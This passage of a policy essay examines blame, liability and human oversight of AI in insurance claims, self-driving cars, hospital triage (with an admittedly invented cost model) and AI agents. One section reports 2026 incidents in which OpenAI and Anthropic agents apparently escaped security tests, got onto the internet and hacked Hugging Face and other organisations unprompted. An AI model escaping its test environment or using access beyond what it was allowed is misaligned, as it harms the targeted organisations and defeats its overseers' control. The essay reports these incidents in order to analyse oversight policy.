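The Cigna report suggests that a law requiring a clinician's approval could produce more reviewers who have only nominal control because they spend a second on each claim. To avoid this, the law would also have to give reviewers time and information.

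### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In September, the *New York Times* reported at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to, according to Slashdot (*Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May*, 2026).

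The headlines describe agents that "went rogue" or acted "on their own". In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, participants heavily blamed an AI that chose to commit a crime nobody had asked for, so many readers probably blamed these agents too. But nobody seems to have measured how the public divided blame among the agents, the companies and the people running the tests.

The official response began on 21 September with a brief from a scientific panel at the United Nations. Nguyen and colleagues cite the brief, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident appears in its title as evidence about the risk of losing human control. The incident therefore certainly influenced the brief, but the brief is not binding.

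Eight days later, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord includes internal monitoring and board oversight, and leaves room for later legislation. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding".

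The government was already worried about AI and hacking before the companies disclosed the incidents. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that officials would use the time to look for cybersecurity threats. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the order followed months of debate within the administration. At least one of the OpenAI incidents happened in May, but the public didn't hear of it until September.

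The June order and the September accord both rely on voluntary cooperation. The order, as these accounts describe it, was mainly about finding dangerous capabilities before release. The accord adds a promise about what the companies' own systems do without permission, and auditors who check whether those systems work as their designers intended. These additions are consistent with the incidents having affected the accord's wording, but they don't prove it, since AI researchers had warned about such behaviour for years and the companies might have agreed to similar language anyway.

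The incidents did not lead the White House to impose binding rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

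Public opinion doesn't explain this leniency. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. At the accord's announcement, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. The pollsters didn't ask whom people blamed for the hacking, and without answers to the same questions from before July, the poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

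Industry influence could also explain the accord. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who attended the White House meeting, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation came before the incidents, and the article does not show that it affected the accord. But the administration also had reasons to want visible action, because it faced midterm elections in November and growing opposition to data centres. A voluntary agreement allowed it to respond to public concern without slowing the industry.

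Oversight may still become stricter. At the time of the accord, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but The Straits Times reports that he didn't say who might sit on it.

### Whether anyone has traced blame to a rule

None of the studies discussed here measured whom the public blamed after an incident and then traced that blame to an actual rule. The experiments recorded only what participants thought, and the four cases begin with what officials did. Killoran and Park describe linking different kinds of blame to legal outcomes as a task for future research.

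Some conclusions are still possible without that link. Timing can rule out a cause. It rules out anger about the dragging in the Cruise case, and it rules out the nH Predict lawsuit as a cause of the federal Medicare rule. The reasons officials give can establish that an incident mattered, as they do for Cruise's suspension. When officials give no reasons, a close match between the incident and the wording of a new rule is weaker evidence, but still stronger than the order of events alone. The accord's promise about unintended hacking closely matches an incident in this way. The California law on insurance denials does too, but it matches the doctors' older complaints just as well.

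The cases also give little support to the idea that one failure quickly leads officials to restrict a whole technology. The measures most clearly tied to an incident applied to one company, while the broader ones were voluntary or addressed problems people had already raised. Perhaps officials generalise less than the participants in Longoni's experiments, or take longer to do so. Four cases are too few to tell, especially as they are well known partly because officials responded. A fair test would have to include failures that angered people but led to no official response.

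Awad's prediction is also largely untested. The Cruise and Waymo cars had no human driver to share the blame, and the AI agents had escaped the people running the tests. The prediction applies best to the insurance case, where UnitedHealth says that people made every decision. If the prediction is right, the public should blame an algorithm less when a reviewer has signed the denial. Legislators who require that signature may then hear fewer complaints about the algorithm, whether or not it has improved.

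## Which level of AI autonomy institutions choose

A law that requires a clinician's signature on every denied claim settles how much an insurer's AI may do without a person. Elsewhere, institutions often make that choice themselves. A hospital that is considering Astra has roughly four options:

- use no AI
- let Astra advise, with the nurse in the loop as an approver
- let Astra act, with the nurse on the loop as a monitor
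- let Astra act alone

The hospital's managers may consider blame as well as how many patients each option would harm and whether the hospital can afford it. They know that people will blame the hospital for some of the harm, and the amount of blame may depend on the option they choose.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that a human alone causes 10 accidents per million decisions, an AI with a human approver causes 7, and an AI alone causes 5. Each accident costs the hospital 1 unit of harm. It also costs something in blame, such as bad press and patients who go elsewhere. All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the monitor to keep it simple. The hospital's total is:

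total cost = accidents × (harm per accident + blame per accident)

In the first of the table's two versions, people blame the hospital a little less when there is an approver, because she takes some of the blame, and much more when nobody is checking the AI. In the second, they blame the hospital equally whoever makes the decision.

| Option | Accidents per million | Uneven blame per accident | Total cost | Equal blame per accident | Total cost |
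|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 |
| AI with a human approver | 7 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| AI alone | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The hospital keeps the human approver when blame is uneven, even though this causes two more accidents per million than letting the AI work alone. It would remove her if blame were equal. If approval weren't an option, uneven blame would make the hospital go back to using a human alone, which is the most dangerous of the three choices.

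The approver makes patients safer only if she catches more errors than she introduces. Suppose she catches one of the AI's five errors but wrongly overrides it in three cases where it was right. That leaves 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 accidents. If she instead caught three errors and introduced two, there would be 4 accidents, and the hospital would keep her under both uneven blame (a total of 5.2) and equal blame (6). So blame and safety conflict in this model only when the approver fails to bring accidents below 5.

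The hospital's decision to keep her is poor evidence that she helps. With uneven blame, it would keep her even if accidents rose to 11 per million, a higher rate than with no AI, because 11 × 1.3 is only 14.3.

The hospital would keep the approver even if blame for the AI alone were well below 2.5. Anything above 0.82 is enough, since 5 × 1.82 is 9.1. In the crash experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, participants blamed a taxi company about twice as much when its car drove itself. Doubling the human-alone figure of 0.5 gives a total of 10 for the AI alone, so the hospital would still keep the approver. However, we can't convert points on a rating scale into costs. The Dutch participants also held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human, which is closer to equal blame.

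The model also assumes that the hospital bears the full cost of the harm. Patients actually bear much of it, so blame could affect the decision more than the table suggests.

### Rules that limit the choice

The European Union's AI Act doesn't pick one of the four options. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. A nurse who approves every score and a nurse who can only step in might both meet these conditions. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law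 can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 protects against nominal control better than a rule that only requires a signature, because it covers what the overseer understands and can do. It even requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised the bias. A company can show an inspector a stop button much more easily than it can show that somebody would press it in time.

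The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed the rules for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) deals more directly with who is responsible for a mistake. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control a car but isn't doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car speeds or runs a red light, that person has committed no offence. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a company is responsible for how the car drives.

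The immunity generally ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed for this (the "transition period") runs out. Users can also lose it by tampering with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. A user who takes over and then crashes because of something the car had already done keeps the immunity if they drove carefully and competently after the handover.

This treats drivers more leniently than the participants in Beckers's experiment did, who held drivers responsible for crashes that came right after the car told them to take over. But a user who still isn't paying attention when the transition period ends loses the protection, so its value depends on how long the period is. Anyone claiming the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period hadn't ended. The proof will often be in the car's data. Axios' *Insurers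 weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025) reports that carmakers keep control of this data unless regulators or industry standards require otherwise, so a driver may need evidence held by the company that would be held responsible if the driver weren't.

Drivers can't rely on the immunity yet either. CMS expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

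China separates cars that assist a driver from cars that replace one. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, reportedly in assisted-driving mode, was involved in a fatal crash. That August, the market regulator proposed barring companies from implying that assisted driving is autonomous, according to China Daily's *China proposes tighter rules on marketing of assisted driving features*. A draft safety standard followed in September. Caixin Global's *China drafts rule to disable assisted driving systems for inattentive drivers* (2025) says that accidents like the Xiaomi crash prompted the draft. If so, the draft differs from the pattern in the American cases, where the measures most clearly tied to an incident bound only one company.

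The draft kept the driver primarily responsible but, according to News18a, also required carmakers' systems to monitor drivers and temporarily lock out anyone who takes their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road too often. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that it also covers data recording and user training. These requirements are a sensible response to the problem at Uber, which had video of its safety drivers but rarely checked it.

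In China, drivers keep full responsibility when assisted driving is on. The Supreme People's Court established this principle in a guiding case, which Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) describes. A man named Wang got drunk, switched on assisted driving, used an illegal device to defeat the monitoring, and fell asleep in the passenger seat. A court sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention. Few people would object to the verdict, but Wang was so clearly at fault that the case doesn't show how a court should treat a sober, attentive driver whom the system misled.

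A draft revision of China's traffic law makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that happen while a car's autonomous driving function is on. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that legislators received the draft for a first reading in August 2026. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on it, said in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that the draft doesn't settle liability during a handover or fully address compensation and criminal charges. He also warned that a carmaker could switch the system off or tamper with it around the time of an accident to avoid liability.

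The table compares these rules:

| Rule | What the person has to do | Who answers for the system's mistakes | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Understand the system well enough to override or stop it | Article 14 leaves this open | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK, self-driving with a user-in-charge | Take over when the car asks | A company, usually until the transition period ends | Expected in late 2027 |
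| China, assisted driving | Stay attentive throughout | The driver | Court guidance in February 2026, technical standard in January 2027 |
| China, autonomous driving | Depends on the level of automation | The manufacturer or importer, for traffic violations | Still a draft in August 2026 |

Governments have been vaguer about military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the US Defense Department asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve every strike. Neither text specifies how much time or information that person must have, so an officer with 20 seconds to confirm a list of targets might count as human control. The nuclear commitment is still easier to defend than most approval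 rules. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are extremely rare and can't be reversed, so the usual objections that approval becomes a dull routine or costs too much don't apply.

### Carmakers and the liability line

A hospital that keeps a nurse beside Astra might be responding to blame, but it could have other reasons. A regulator may require her, an insurer may charge more without her, she may catch more errors than she causes, or the hospital may not have found a cheaper arrangement that works. To tell these reasons apart, we need to see what institutions do when one of them changes and the others don't, which rarely happens in practice.

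Carmakers come closest to showing how liability affects the level of autonomy institutions choose, because their legal position changes sharply between two levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 ("conditional automation"), the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person has to take over when asked. S&P Global (2026) says that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, and that enhanced Level 2 systems (often called "Level 2+") appeal to customers while staying below that threshold. S&P Global (2025) reported that the expected liability had led some carmakers to delay Level 3. *Self-driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that some have retreated from Level 3 "precisely because of this liability risk".

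The best-known retreats from Level 3 automated driving had commercial reasons, although they resemble the case of the hospital that keeps its approver. Mercedes publicly accepted legal responsibility for its Level 3 system, according to WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz takes legal responsibility*, but later removed it from the updated S-Class. BMW launched a Level 3 system in 2024 and planned to drop it from the 7 Series in April 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both decisions to expensive technology that drivers could use in only a few situations. BMW's system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, while its cheaper Level 2 assistant works at up to 130 km/h. heise's *Autonomous Driving* adds that Mercedes had seen little customer interest.

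Both companies had already launched a Level 3 system, so fear of liability can't be the whole reason they stopped. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes also moved engineers to a faster Level 3 system and a driverless robotaxi, which a company mainly trying to avoid responsibility would be unlikely to do. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward 'Eyes-Off' Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026) reports that other carmakers are also pushing towards cars that let drivers look away from the road, partly under pressure from Chinese competitors, even though analysts expect this to increase manufacturers' liability.

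Customers also influence which level of automation carmakers choose. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that American drivers' preferences had moved towards Level 2, and that malfunction was their most common worry. A carmaker that sells what these drivers want will keep a human in charge, whether or not it has considered who would be blamed for a failure.

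Liability can deter a carmaker even if the public wouldn't blame it, and insurers may charge for uncertainty as well as for the risk of crashes. Axios expects liability to shift towards carmakers and software providers once no driver has to stay involved, and says that cars that pass control back and forth with a driver are especially hard to insure. An insurer that can't find out who was in control may prefer an arrangement where a human is always responsible, even if it results in more accidents.

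In China, drivers may have to pay first for a crash that happens while a Level 3 system is driving. iChongqing reports that under pilot rules modelled mainly on Shenzhen's, a driver who is present pays the compensation and can then claim it back from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. This gives carmakers less reason to avoid Level 3.

### A driver in London's robotaxis

Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in self-driving cars with a licensed driver at the wheel. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies had two legal routes and took the older one, a private hire licence, which requires a driver who is ready to intervene and stays legally responsible for the whole journey. A permit scheme that allows driverless trials had been open since 15 May,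 but no operator in London had completed even its first stage.

Popa says the car has a driver for legal rather than technical reasons. That explains why the car needs a driver under this licence, but not why the companies chose the licence. They may have wanted to start quickly, avoid an untried permit process or gain more experience before removing the driver. They may also have liked having someone else legally responsible, but none of their reported statements shows this.

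The driver's position in Britain's first robotaxi service resembles that of the safety driver in Tempe. Britain's user-in-charge immunity protects people from blame for a self-driving car, but it won't help this driver because Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, not as automated ones.

### Who approves what an agent does

Companies that deploy AI agents have more freedom than carmakers, and some have started to argue against human approval. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Brandwine compared them to emergency-room staff, who rush to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

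Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it is acting for. That employee is responsible for the result, even if nobody approved the step that went wrong. If his own agent writes a script that causes an outage, Brandwine says, "that's still my responsibility". Narrow permissions and automatic safeguards replace the approver.

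His stated reason is safety, and the evidence on how many errors overseers miss supports him. Hembree also points to a commercial reason. Amazon sells AI agents, and its customers can't run thousands of them at full speed if a person has to approve each action. Both motives could apply, and the public statements don't show which matters more.

Amazon's plan would be attractive in the hospital model too, because it removes the approver but keeps an employee whom people can blame. If blame for the institution stayed at 0.3 per accident while accidents fell to 5, the total would be 6.5, lower than anything in the table. This depends on people blaming an absent owner as readily as someone who clicked "approve". Arnestad's experiments, in which people blamed a car's owner for not using a manual mode, suggest that they might.

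Google, Microsoft and IBM seem to be saying different things, though Hembree describes them as reaching the same position as Amazon. A Google Cloud executive described AI-led cyber defence "overseen by humans". Microsoft's chief executive talked about building workers' judgment into AI systems. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development, and warned that merely putting a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". Of these statements, only IBM's warning is mainly about blame.

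Expert opinion has moved towards naming a responsible person. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed 29 experts in September 2026, and 72% agreed that governance which treats agents as autonomous decision makers "will fail". The accompanying article advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision". It also advised them to "govern the system, not the agent", so that developers and deployers share the responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than arranging for responsibility to be shared. The survey covers what experts recommend rather than what companies do, and the 21 experts who agreed with such a broad statement may have different policies in mind.

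An interview study in the same article suggests what the named person's job can be like. Lee, Mutlu and Lee spoke to 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to support decisions. Some used AI that only assisted them, while others had to explain decisions the system had made by itself, such as rejected loans. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Managers whose AI set schedules or allocated work found that they had to justify departing from its output. An AI that is meant only to advise may therefore decide most cases in practice, because disagreeing with it takes more effort and carries more risk.

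The researchers chose these workers for contrast, so we can't use them to estimate how common each arrangement is. They also didn't interview the managers who bought the systems, so we don't know whether anyone wanted the workers to absorb the blame.

### The case for requiring human approval

In the hospital model, a law requiring an approver would have no effect when blame is uneven, because the hospital would keep one anyway. When blame is equal, the law would force the hospital to keep an approver it would otherwise go without, causing two extra accidents per million. Defenders of such a law therefore need to show either that approvers can perform better than they do in the model, or that they are worth having for reasons other than catching errors.

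Legitimacy is one such reason. Many people think a judge should decide whether someone goes to prison even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes, because the public has given the judge that power and can hold her to account for its use. On this view, error rates don't settle who should decide, just as a poll's accuracy wouldn't justify replacing an election with it. I think this is the best argument for human decisions in courts and government. It is much weaker for triage or driving, where most patients and pedestrians presumably care more about surviving than about who was in charge.

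Legitimacy also depends on whether the person really makes the decision. A judge who signs whatever the algorithm recommends gives its recommendations the authority of her office without using her own judgment.

People also need a way to contest a decision. Some of the workers in the interview study wanted to record exceptions that weren't in the system's data, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. A loan officer who hears about the emergency has information that the AI lacks. A human is most likely to improve on an accurate system when she has such information and the authority to change the outcome.

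One reply is that contestability requires a person to hear appeals, not to approve every decision. That would be cheaper, and the person would see the cases people complain about. But it protects only those who complain, and the lawsuit against UnitedHealth suggests that very few patients might appeal.

The last argument for having a human approver is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and an approver at least gives the injured person a human to question. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to the word "autonomous" because engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. They argue that when a company explains a failure by saying its agent acted autonomously, it draws attention away from the people who trained the agent, set its permissions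 and deployed it.

However, if the fault lies in the agent's permissions, the person to question is whoever set them, not whoever approved the action. Medsker and Virmani's argument supports keeping a record of those earlier decisions at least as much as it supports requiring a person's final approval.

### The case against, and some replies

The main case against mandatory approval is that approvers miss many errors, and may miss more as AI improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls this an "accuracy-trust paradox". People tend to trust accurate systems, and are less likely to notice when a system they trust fails. Suppose a nurse reviews 200 scores per shift. If Astra makes one mistake in 100 scores, the nurse sees two per shift. If it makes one in 10,000, she sees one every 50 shifts, after months of approving correct scores.

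Defenders can reply that if errors are that rare, missing them does less damage overall. A hospital could also insert fake errors to keep the nurse alert, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital could then measure how many errors she catches. Article 14 doesn't clearly require such a measurement, and most arguments about oversight lack one. Fake errors wouldn't help if she had too little time or information to recognise a real one.

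Approval is also slow, which can be dangerous when a patient deteriorates before anyone approves his score. One compromise is to require approval only for decisions that are serious, hard to reverse and able to wait. Katia Walsh, a member of the MIT Sloan panel, took roughly this position, saying that agents shouldn't make decisions autonomously when the stakes are high but that autonomy "may be just fine" elsewhere. This rule is hard to apply because an agent can combine many small, reversible steps into something that nobody can undo.

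Another objection is that if people treat nominal control as real, a law requiring human approvers also creates people to blame. But the law can keep a person involved without holding her responsible for the machine's mistakes, as Britain's user-in-charge rule does. A similar rule for hospitals might protect a nurse who took reasonable care in the time she had, and hold the hospital and the vendor responsible for the rest. Having a nurse approve the machine's decisions would then no longer reduce the hospital's blame, at least in court, so the hospital would have more reason to check whether she was preventing any accidents.

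People can also oversee an AI without approving each decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study how the AI performs over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. A reviewer who looks at 10,000 of Astra's scores together might notice that it underrates chest pain in younger women, which a nurse who sees 200 scores in a shift probably wouldn't. The reviewer could correct the flaw without overriding any correct scores. But the reviewer couldn't save a patient who is in the waiting room now, so a hospital that relied on systemic oversight alone would need good evidence that Astra rarely makes a mistake that a nurse would have caught.
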